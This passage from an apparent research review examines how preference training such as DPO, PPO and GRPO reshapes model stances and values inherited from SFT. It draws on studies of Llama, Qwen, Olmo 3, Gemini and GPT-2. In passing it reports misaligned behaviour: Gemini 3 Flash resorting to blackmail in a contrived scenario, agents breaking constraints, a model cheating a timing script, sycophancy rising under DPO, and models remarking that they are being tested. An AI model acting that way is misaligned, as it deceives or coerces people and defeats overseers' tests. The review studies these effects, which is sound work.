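Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the model already leans towards but shifts the model only partway towards one it doesn't. Their main example is Llama's stance on immigration, where support rose by 0.53 when they rewarded support. When they rewarded opposition, the appendix shows that opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06, although the main text labels the 0.46 change as support.

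The appendix also shows that immigration was atypical. On abortion, the model had been neutral at least 85% of the time, but opposition rose by 0.90, so it ended up opposing abortion in at least 90% of its answers. On five of the 11 topics, opposition rose by more than 0.5 and must have become the majority stance. The clearest true reversal was on climate policy, where support for action was at least 0.40 before training and fell by 0.40, while opposition rose by 0.57. Averaged over all topics, DPO moved Llama slightly further when training it to oppose than to support.

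The SFT stance did matter in other runs. Under DPO, Qwen moved about half as far when the target was opposition as when it was support. The contrast was clearest under SimPO, which moved both models towards support on average but hardly moved either towards opposition. SimPO has no reference model, so a penalty on distance from the SFT model can't be the reason. It seems easier to make a common stance more common than to build up a rare one, even when the loss has no term that preserves the old stance.

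#### How far to trust the comparison of algorithms

DPO's lead over PPO and SimPO can't show that the loss itself makes the difference, because DPO's learning rate was 20 times higher. Bhatia and colleagues followed published recommendations for each method, so the comparison is still a fair way to judge what practitioners would get.

They attribute PPO's weak effect to its KL penalty and report that a smaller penalty allowed larger drifts. But the penalty coefficient β was only 0.05. At the exact optimum for that β, one extra point of reward multiplies the odds of an answer by e²⁰, or about 485 million. If the reward model had learned to favour the rewarded stance even slightly, the optimal policy would have shifted far towards it. More likely, PPO never got near its optimum, because it used a small learning rate and fewer than 900 updates.

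For SimPO, they point to the margin in its loss, which is the amount by which the preferred answer's average log-probability per token is meant to exceed the rejected one's. They argue that training mostly stops once a pair reaches this margin. But with their settings, a pair whose answers start with equal averages has 62% of its maximum weight in the update, and a pair that has just reached the margin still has 50%. Changing the margin also made little difference to the drifts. The low learning rate seems at least as good an explanation.

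The paper's description of β in DPO is also puzzling. It states that a smaller β keeps the model closer to the reference and a larger one permits bigger changes, and it reports that experiments with several values confirm this. Its formula for the loss implies the opposite, as does its account of PPO. A larger β does make DPO's first gradients bigger, so very short training could in principle produce such a result, but optimisers like Adam rescale each step and cancel most of that effect. A mistake in the wording seems more likely. Either way, the claim is a poor reason to raise β when trying to reverse a model's stance.

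In the appendix's results for models fine-tuned on Alpaca, rewarding opposition with PPO raised it by an average of 0.36 across the topics, compared with 0.27 for DPO, and by as much as 0.54 on economic and social policy. These figures would overturn the claim that PPO preserves what SFT taught. But the appendix gives identical magnitudes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B in every cell, although the drift times differ. At least one set must be a copying error, so it's unclear which model moved this much.

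All these results come from short answers to single questions. The new stances transferred to questions on the same topics that were not among the training prompts. Bhatia and colleagues did not test the stances in long conversations or train the models further to see whether the old ones came back.

### On-policy and offline answers

PPO trains on answers the model writes itself, whereas DPO in these experiments used answers written by a much larger model. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when this difference matters. They used simple bandit problems, in which a learner picks one of several options and gets a reward, and language models trained on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback data.

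The study compared methods by whether they sample new answers during training and whether they have a "negative gradient", meaning they explicitly lower the probability of bad answers. PPO does both. Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of bad answers but doesn't sample new answers, and SFT on the preferred answers does neither.

Plain SFT on good examples could be enough when the best answers were already likely under the reference model. When they were unlikely, sampling answers from the model during training and lowering the probability of bad answers each helped, and combining the two helped more. The choice of method should matter most in a reversal, because the desired behaviour is by definition unlikely under the reference model.

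SFT and reinforcement learning differ partly because of their objectives. SFT on a set of good answers minimises a loss that becomes very large if the model gives any of them a tiny probability, so the model has to spread probability over all of them. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can concentrate probability on a few good answers and leave little for the rest. Tajwar and colleagues call this mode-seeking behaviour and show that it can move probability away from bad answers faster. It makes answers less varied, but that is often fine when the aim is to change a disposition. A user who believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon needs one good correction, and it doesn't matter if the model rarely produces a hundred others.

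On-policy sampling changes which answers the training corrects. As the model changes, it makes different mistakes, and fresh samples contain them, whereas training on a fixed dataset keeps correcting the mistakes of whichever model wrote it. On-policy sampling doesn't add any new human judgements, since a reward model fitted to the old comparisons scores the new answers.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) develops this into a theory. Coverage is, roughly, how well the training answers represent those that the ideal policy would write. The coverage of a fixed dataset never changes. In on-policy DPO, each update moves the model closer to the ideal policy, so its next batch has better coverage and the next update is more accurate. The proof requires batches above a certain size that depends on coverage. With smaller batches, this cycle of improvement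 may never start, and this is likely for a model that hardly ever shows the desired behaviour.

Developers often compromise between online and offline methods. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that fully online methods are expensive because they have to keep calling a human or a reward model during training. It instead generates one batch of answers from the model before DPO begins. Developers can mix such a batch with existing data from other models. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online methods often produce better results but defends further work on offline ones.

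The results on contested topics seem to conflict with a general advantage for on-policy training. For the WildChat models, offline DPO moved stances much further than on-policy PPO, although the learning rates may explain this. Offline data does have an advantage in a reversal, because another model can write the answers that the model being trained won't. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes outside examples as a way to expose a model to behaviour it wouldn't reliably produce, and on-policy training as a way to correct what it actually does. However, it classes most offline preference training as reshaping behaviour the model can already produce.

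### The sampling limit

If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that it turns up at least once in n independent samples, so that on-policy training can reward it, is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each sample has a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. That chance reaches 50% at about 693,000 samples and 95% at about 3 million. The PPO runs on contested topics went through 9,453 prompts three times. With one answer per prompt, that makes about 28,000 answers, and the chance that such a behaviour appears in any of them is below 3%.

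Sampling the behaviour once isn't enough either. One rewarded answer among 100,000 competes with every other difference in reward, and the model may not produce anything similar again for a long time.

The limit is especially clear in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which developers often use to train models on mathematics and code. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. If every answer in the group fails, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no signal about which answers to favour.

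Most opinions are much more common than this. A stance with a probability of 2% would appear in more than 500 of the 28,000 answers, so the sampling limit alone probably doesn't explain why PPO failed to teach opposition to climate policy. The limit matters more for behaviour that SFT has almost completely removed, or that requires several unlikely choices in a row.

Developers can also train in a behaviour that the model almost never produces. They can first fine-tune on a few examples, include another model's answers in the training data, or add an instruction that brings the behaviour out and later train without it. They can also reward partial progress. If each round of training doubled the odds of the target behaviour, 20 rounds would take it from one in a million to about one in two. This only works if some of the model's initial samples are already closer to the target than others,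 since otherwise the first round has nothing to reward.

### Repeating the training

Repeating preference training is therefore a natural way to extend its reach. In iterative DPO, developers train for one round, let the new model write answers, collect preferences on them and train again, usually with the new model as the reference. In theory, resetting the reference lets small changes accumulate into large ones, but mistakes in the preferences can accumulate in the same way.

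In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of preference training on Llama 3.2 3B with the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In each round, a reward model ranked the new answers, and the researchers swapped 10% of the labels to imitate rater errors. The win rate against the SFT model peaked in the second round and fell in the third.

Their remedy is to use a weighted average of the models from all the rounds so far as the next reference. They learn the weights from preference data and add a term that keeps the average from collapsing onto a single model. Without that term the final win rate was 63.0%, and with the best setting it was 68.4%. A judge's overall preference says little about any one disposition, but the experiment does show that more rounds can make a model worse when the labels are noisy. (Fu and Xue also write that a large β can let the model move too far from the reference,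 although they define β as the strength of the constraint. Their formula implies the reverse here too.)

#### Trait amplification

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues measured specific traits rather than overall quality in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). They gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, a mystical tone they call "bliss" and a superstitious optimism they call "lucky". They then trained each generation on text written by the previous one and had GPT-4o-mini score the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

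With SFT, traits mostly stayed level or faded, and the exceptions were fragile. In one case, the "lucky" trait grew when the first dataset had 24 examples but died out when it had 26. Training on free-form documents instead of chat answers amplified traits in only 12 of 270 trials. Each cycle retrained the original model to imitate the latest outputs, and imitation tends to lose a little of the trait each time.

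DPO behaved differently. The procedure was:

1. Train the original model to prefer a small set of answers that show the trait to its own ordinary answers.
2. Sample new answers from the trained model and mark them as preferred.
3. Sample answers from the original model and mark them as rejected.
4. Continue training the latest model on these pairs, with that model as the reference, and return to step 2.

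In the main experiment, Qwen 3 4B began with 100 examples of the "lucky" trait. Its score for the trait started near the original model's level, then rose over the cycles in most configurations, reaching an extreme in some runs. "Bliss" followed the same pattern. The labels only marked the latest model's answers as better than the original's, and no judge in the loop checked for luck or mysticism, so whatever differences there were between the two models kept growing.

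When each cycle started again from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset for each cycle, and its growth stopped after the second cycle. The accumulation therefore seems to depend on carrying the weights forward, as one would expect if each cycle can change the model only by a limited amount.

Repeated preference training can evidently make a faint disposition dominant. Developers could use this to strengthen a wanted behaviour that one round of training barely establishes. It could also strengthen unwanted behaviour, and Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a likely candidate because users may keep preferring agreeable answers. They recommend limiting how many rounds build on each other.

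The study scored each trait on only 12 questions, and its loop always treated the newest answer as the winner, though real raters might not always prefer it. The judge still rated the models' answers as fairly coherent, but in the example that the researchers examined most closely, sentences had become very short by the fourth cycle. The runs also strengthened traits that the models initially had little of, which may be easier than reversing a trait that SFT had made strong.

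### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

The sampling limit is central to a larger dispute about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Most researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure shows how many problems the model can solve at all, even if only occasionally.

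Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

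Because a model can guess a number correctly after enough attempts, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models sometimes solved. The base model reasoned validly at least once on 24 of 25 problems. They conclude that the training made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and that it narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did extend its range.

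ProRL, another 2025 project, came to the opposite conclusion, that long enough training can teach a model to solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested this in a setting where they knew everything the model had seen. They pretrained a small transformer on strings of symbols with simple rewriting rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then used GRPO to train it to reduce long strings to a single target symbol, rewarding only the final result.

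The answers had a limit of 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. The pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems when given 1,024 attempts at each, and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a", which no single step in pretraining had done.

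This is consistent with the sampling limit, because 60% of the training problems were at the easiest level, where the pretrained model solved half of the test problems within 64 attempts. It could earn rewards there, discover a few shortcuts and then use them on problems it had never solved. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) agrees with Yue and colleagues that these algorithms make no progress if the base model can't produce any correct answer. That is true of a single problem trained in isolation, but a model that earns rewards on easy problems may still learn to solve a hard one.

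Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared GRPO with a method that imitates only successful answers. Imitation improved faster at first, then levelled off. It copied everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened not to spoil the result. GRPO also learned from failed answers and made such steps rarer. They found a similar expansion of range in Qwen 3 4B on a task of simplifying logic circuits.

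Other recent experiments suggest that both sides are partly right. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on chess games and then on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the SFT model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes made correct moves more likely that had been "nearly absent" (below 5% probability), but it also strengthened wrong moves. Some of the "nearly absent" moves would still almost always appear in a batch of 64 samples. First-attempt accuracy rose steadily with training, but pass@16 hardly improved in the larger models.

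Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether reinforcement learning improves accuracy simply by making likely answers more likely. They sampled from a sharpened version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model's distribution, without further training. On 120 competition problems, this was no better than ordinary sampling. But when about 4% of the base model's tokens came from the trained model, as in the Qwen Pilot Team's experiment, the base model recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. Forcing it to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. The combined system also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model alone, so training had reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

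Reinforcement learning still depends heavily on what the model already knows. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) found that two general language models stopped improving at chess puzzles early in reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning them first on 1,000 examples of expert reasoning didn't help. The models had probably seen too little chess in pretraining. Nearly all these experiments used small models, and Yue and colleagues restrict their own claim to the methods of the time, so their result doesn't establish a fixed limit.

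The dispute applies to preference training only by analogy. A hard proof may require an ability the model lacks, but reversing a stance usually doesn't. The rewards also differ, because a program can check a sum, while a reward model reproduces any bias and noise in the raters' choices.

Above all, a disposition is a matter of how often a model does something. When a model answers one question for one user, the relevant measure is something like pass@1, which neither side doubts reinforcement learning can change. Large values of k matter when developers want to prevent a behaviour. A model that gives in to mistaken users 4% of the time has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent conversations. Even at a rate of one in 100,000, it would do so about ten times in a million conversations.

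## Comparing released models stage by stage

In released models, preference training has reversed some inherited dispositions and barely changed others, sometimes in the same run. DPO undid part of the caution that SFT had taught Olmo 3. On safety tests, Gemini models whose training stopped after SFT behaved much like the finished models. These comparisons cover training at full scale, which small experiments can't, but they make it harder to tell what caused a change.

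### Olmo 3's values at each stage

The developers of Olmo 3 published the model as it stood after each training stage. Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, used these checkpoints to track the values of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version. They tested it after each of five stages: pretraining, SFT on reasoning examples, further SFT on direct answers, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

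The test has 43,960 queries, each of which lets a model favour one value over another. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026) quotes one in which a volunteer on a cold case asks how police can recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive. The competing values are "legal justice" and "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance, so it scored 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 out of 6 for experience sharing. For Olmo, a judge model scored each answer using 14 sample answers, which ranged from strongly opposing one of the two values to strongly favouring it.

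Sun and colleagues grouped the values into 265 categories and treated each query as a match in which the higher-scoring value wins. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model that compares values instead of answers.

To compare stages, Sun and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking of values changed most during the second round of SFT and during DPO, less during the first round of SFT, and least during reinforcement learning. Safety-related values, including "trauma responsiveness", rose during SFT, whose data contained explicit safety examples. They then fell during DPO, while less cautious values, including "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure", rose. Sun and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning changed little because its rewards depended only on whether answers were correct.

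A ranking is relative, so a value can fall simply because others gained. Rankings also describe some models much better than others. Hua and colleagues used them to predict which value would win in held-out queries, and were right 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini (chance is 50%).

### How much of the change is refusal

Most of the change during DPO came from Olmo becoming less inclined to refuse. For some values, the highest-scoring sample answers are refusals, such as declining to reproduce a protected text out of respect for intellectual property. If a model stops refusing, its scores on all these values fall together, even if nothing else about its answers has changed.

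*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a longer account of the study, describes a second version of the test without this problem. This version uses only queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not refuse, and none of its sample answers is a refusal. The values linked to refusal in the original test still tended to move together, though less strongly, so some broader caution seems to have changed as well.

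Sun and colleagues could also predict much of the change from the preference data, without running DPO. For each pair, they took the model's hidden vectors for the two answers and subtracted one from the other. They averaged these differences over the dataset and measured how far the average points in the direction of each value:

predicted change in value v ∝ ⟨average of [h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)], d_v⟩

Here h(y) is the hidden vector for answer y, and d_v is a direction that Sun and colleagues extracted from the sample answers for value v. The predicted order of the changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741 with the actual order. As they point out, the method may only be detecting whether the pairs reward refusing, so the correlation is less impressive than it sounds. Still, using 1% of the dataset gave similar predictions, so the pressure seems to be spread thinly over many pairs rather than coming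 from a few extreme ones.

In two further runs, the researchers trained the SFT model on 16,000 of the preference pairs, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. The swapped labels made the model more cautious, which was the direction SFT had already taken it, and changed its values more than the original labels did. With the same texts, it was therefore easier to push the model further in that direction than to turn it back. Training on the full dataset, which is much larger, did turn it back.

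Training on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF made the model less safe, even though the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones. The likely reason is that the preferred answers were still far less safe than what the model would have written without this training. A preference label records only which of two texts is better, but offline training can also make the model write more like both of them.

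### Other behaviours in the same family of models

DPO has also removed most of a tendency that SFT did not change. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tested whether models give advice that overlooks the user's goal. When prompts combined a practical constraint with signs of distress, the OLMo 2 7B base model made this error 52.3% of the time. The rate was still 52.3% after SFT but fell to 13.8% after DPO. This is among the clearest cases in a released model of preference training overturning tested behaviour that goes back to pretraining.

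In Olmo 3 7B, by contrast, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). When the researchers trained the SFT model on separate parts of the preference data, pairs judged by a GPT model produced less sycophancy than pairs in which a large Qwen 3 model wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one wrote the rejected answer. *Olmo 3* describes a strong contrast between the two answers as critical for benchmark gains, but a large model differs from a tiny one in many ways, and training on such pairs can move the model toward the large one in all of them.

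Some weaknesses barely changed at any stage. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) scored how well Olmo 3 distinguishes fabricated statistics from sound ones. The score was 0.02 after both SFT and DPO, and 0.06 after the last round of reinforcement learning. A similar score for spotting incoherent research methods fell from 0.44 after SFT to 0.39 after DPO, then rose to 0.61 after the last round of reinforcement learning. The preference pairs probably did little to reward checking numbers.

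Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is not always as neutral as it looked in the values test. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* counted how often models remark that they may be in a test. SFT raised the rate, DPO lowered it sharply, and reinforcement learning raised it again. About three more weeks of the same reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate in the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

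A change in behavior can also appear too rarely for an ordinary test to catch. In *Model Diff Amplification*, the interpretability company Goodfire sampled OLMo 2 1B's answers to one harmful request. The model refused all 50,000 times before reinforcement learning and complied about once in 100 times afterwards. With no compliance in 50,000 samples, the original rate was unlikely to be above about 0.006%, so it probably rose at least 160-fold. A developer who sampled the final model ten times would have about a 90% chance of seeing only refusals.

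### Why Olmo changed when other models did not

The drop in caution does not necessarily contradict Bhatia and colleagues' finding of little drift after SFT, because the two studies measured different behaviour after training on different data. The standard preference pairs in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments rarely contrasted one stance with another, so they gave little training signal on opinions. Olmo's data gave a more direct signal on refusal, since it included pairs in which one answer complied with a request and the other declined. Olmo's dataset was also several times larger.

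The measures are sensitive to different changes. A ranking of 265 values can change a good deal when one disposition that many of the values share weakens slightly, while a stance on immigration changes only if the model's answers about immigration change.

Training on UltraFeedback raised support for a topic mostly at the expense of neutral answers, which in the SFT data were often refusals. Some of the drift that Bhatia and colleagues observed may therefore have come from models becoming more willing to answer, as Olmo did.

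### Gemini without its later stages

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a comparison that is closer to an experiment. As Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) describes, the team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, gave them SFT on Gemini's own mixture of data, and stopped there. It then compared these models with the production versions on several kinds of test:

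- dilemmas in a single prompt, scored for how often the model makes the wrong decision and how often it notices that it is in a test
- ODCV, a benchmark of whether agents break constraints to reach a goal
- harmless requests that look harmful, and requests that really are harmful
- a programming task in which the model can cheat against a timing script instead of writing faster code
- 50,000 anonymised user prompts from AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, with automatic raters looking for each unwanted behaviour

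The SFT-only and production models had "remarkably similar" scores across the tests. The team did not expect this and concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT combined. It did not extend the claim to other model families and noted that future versions of Gemini may differ. It also warned that many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms.

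This is good evidence that the later stages were not needed to produce these scores, but much weaker evidence that they could not have changed them, because Google may not have trained hard against these behaviours. One reader of the post suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective. Others asked whether the SFT run used the same data and settings as the production models, and how much of the result was due to pretraining alone. The comparison also removes all the later stages together, so it does not separate the effects of preference training from those of reinforcement learning on other rewards.

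### When the SFT answers come from a trained model

A disposition attributed to SFT may have begun in an older model. Developers often take their SFT example answers from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning, and training on those answers can pass on that model's traits.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) investigated where two odd traits of Gemini 3 Flash come from. The model sometimes doubts that the year is 2026, and it sometimes resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. The team trained the pretrained version of Flash on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, with answers from different teacher models. Both traits persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers. They largely disappeared with Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

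A small part of the data could determine whether a trait appeared. Using Gemini's answers for the 734 prompts that involved dates, and Olmo's for all the others, was enough to bring back the confusion about the year. Using Gemini's answers for 540 role-playing prompts was likewise enough to bring back blackmail. But a third trait, expressing distress when a user keeps insisting that the model is wrong, did not depend much on the teacher.

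The team points out that developers could use this route on purpose, by training a behaviour into a teacher with reinforcement learning and then passing it on through SFT. The team did not establish which stage gave Gemini 3.1 Pro its own traits. If some came from preference training, anyone comparing Flash before and after its later stages would still attribute them to SFT.

Opinions can spread in the same way. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to favour one demographic group's survey answers, then used them to teach smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. The students acquired their teachers' leanings from ordinary task data that contained no explicit opinion questions.

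### Reward models with values of their own

In RLHF, the reward model usually starts out as a language model and can inherit that model's leanings, so the signal meant to correct a disposition can also carry one.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, all built on Llama or Gemma. They used 54 prompts, half of them variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asking for the worst thing. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. The researchers then checked how each model ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "love" and "friends".

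On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, as it should if the difference is one of values. The effect was moderate, with a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between the two groups. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, communion words outnumbered agency words in both families, by an average of five to none in Gemma-based models and 3.7 to 2.3 in Llama-based models.

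The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already showed the same split in their probabilities. To test whether preference data would remove it, Christian and colleagues built reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and the same 77,000 preference pairs. The gap narrowed during the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In runs on a second dataset, with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, but a substantial reduction took roughly 100,000 pairs. Even after 100,000 pairs, reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma.

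Two published reward models still had a large gap between them after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. However, their developers used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

One plausible reason for the persistence is that few preference pairs contrast freedom with love. When the labels contain no information about a value, the reward model's scores for that value depend only on the leaning it inherited.

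A small bias in the reward can have a large effect. If a reward model gives communion answers an unearned bonus of 0.2 points, the exact optimum at β = 0.1 multiplies their odds by e², or about 7. If developers build the reward model from the SFT model they want to correct, it may share the habit it is supposed to penalise. It is unclear how large these effects are in finished assistants, because Christian and colleagues studied the reward models' scores for single words and did not train language models on those scores.

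### Separating a stage from its starting point

When DPO leaves a disposition in place, comparing checkpoints does not show whether the disposition was hard to change or the data never favored different behavior. Liu and colleagues separated these explanations by training many models from different starting points. They took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans choose different answers, and mixed the two parties' answers in 11 proportions. They used SFT on these mixtures to produce 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from one that always sided with Republicans to one that sided with Democrats 99% of the time. They then trained each version again on every mixture.

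A second round of SFT brought all 11 models to an even split when the new data was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on perfectly balanced data left them close to where they had started. The most partisan models needed data with a clear majority for the other side.

The exact solution of the training objective predicts this difference. If raters are evenly divided, both answers have the same reward and the optimum is the reference model, however partisan it is. If 70% of raters favour one answer, the optimum at β = 0.1 multiplies that answer's odds by about 4,800. SFT works differently, because its loss is lowest when the model gives answers in the same proportions as the data. A political leaning that survives balanced preference data is therefore not evidence that preference training failed to overturn it, since the data gave no reward for changing it.

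The order of stages also matters. Liu and colleagues found that DPO followed by GRPO exaggerated the majority view in the data less than GRPO followed by DPO. They suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that it gives nearly the same answer every time, which leaves GRPO few differences in reward to learn from. The effect of DPO in one company's pipeline may therefore be a poor predictor of its effect in another's.

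Each stage also combines data, a loss and settings, and changing one of these at a time gives better evidence about cause. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops Olmo, describes how Goodfire did this after DPO made Olmo less likely to refuse harmful requests, for instance when the user presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one did not. In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, training on a corrected dataset improved both safety and general performance, so the pairs, rather than DPO as a method, caused at least part of the drop in refusals.

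An overall safety score would probably have missed the problem. *Safety on Safety Evaluation Suite*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists Olmo 3 7B Instruct at 0.895 after SFT, 0.899 after DPO and 0.876 at the end of training. Goodfire's search of the data also found changes that few people would have thought to test for. For example, preference training made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

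## What preference training changes inside the network

Preference training usually changes a network's weights only slightly, and parts of the network that produced the old behaviour survive it. But small changes spread over a whole network can alter its behaviour completely, and a surviving part may no longer have much effect on what the model writes. These findings are therefore not enough to show that the old disposition is still there and only superficially hidden, though many researchers infer that it is and may often be right.

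### Toxic text in GPT-2

The best-known evidence comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, who studied how DPO makes GPT-2 medium produce less toxic text. At each token position, this model carries a hidden vector of 1,024 numbers, which each of its 24 layers reads and adds to. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 4,096 neurons. The MLP's output is a sum over those neurons:

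MLP(h) = Σᵢ f(h · kᵢ) × vᵢ

Here h is the hidden vector, and neuron i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The function f turns the match between h and kᵢ into the neuron's activation, a number. A neuron whose key matches h well adds a large multiple of its value vector to h, which makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely.

To find neurons that promote toxic text, the researchers first trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from the model's hidden vectors whether a comment is toxic. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Because the probe is linear, it defines one direction in the space of hidden vectors, so they could search for value vectors that point the same way. The tokens these vectors promote most are largely insults and swear words. Subtracting a multiple of one such vector from the last layer's hidden vectors lowered the average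 toxicity score of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305, so the direction affects what the model writes.

They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one toxic. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the toxicity score fell to 0.208. Yet the toxic value vectors had barely changed. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the same weights before DPO, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

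Preference training had changed how strongly the toxic neurons fired. Earlier layers now shifted the hidden vector away from those neurons' keys, mostly through neurons that are nearly idle on such prompts. GPT-2's activation function gives an idle neuron a slightly negative activation rather than zero, so a change in its value vector reaches the hidden vector with the sign reversed. Tiny changes can have a large effect if their contributions all point the same way. For example, if training moves a value vector by −0.01 along some direction and the neuron's activation is −0.1, the neuron adds 0.001 along that direction. Ten thousand such neurons add 10, whereas if their changes had random signs, the total would typically be about 0.1.

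Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the toxic neurons rather than removing them. When they made a few of these neurons easier to trigger, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model's ability to predict ordinary text did not change.

This is good evidence that the neurons that promote toxic text still work, but weaker evidence that the model is still disposed to produce it. The same neurons may help it predict the next line of a quarrel in a novel, and a model without them might know less about language. Researchers also had to know which neurons to amplify to bring the toxicity back. Prompts chosen to provoke toxic text activated these neurons much less than before.

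### An effect spread over the whole network

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three larger models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They confirmed that DPO hardly changes the value vectors, but corrected part of the earlier account by finding that lower activation of toxic neurons explains only a small part of the drop in toxicity.

The researchers measured this by activation patching, setting the activations of chosen neurons in the original model to their average values after DPO and leaving everything else alone. Patching the 256 neurons best aligned with toxicity reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

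The rest of the effect was spread widely. In Llama, about 240,000 neurons, just over half of those in its MLPs, pushed less in the toxic direction after DPO, while the others pushed more. Among the neurons that helped, those pointing towards toxicity became less active and those pointing away became more active. Patching only the helpful neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. The GPT-2 and Mistral results aren't surprising, since patching left out every neuron that had moved the wrong way.

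Yang and colleagues then imitated DPO without training. While the model wrote, they changed the activations of 55% of its neurons by just 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. The table also gives F1, which measures how far the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlap with the real ones:

| Model | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, edit | F1, original | F1, DPO | F1, edit |
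|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
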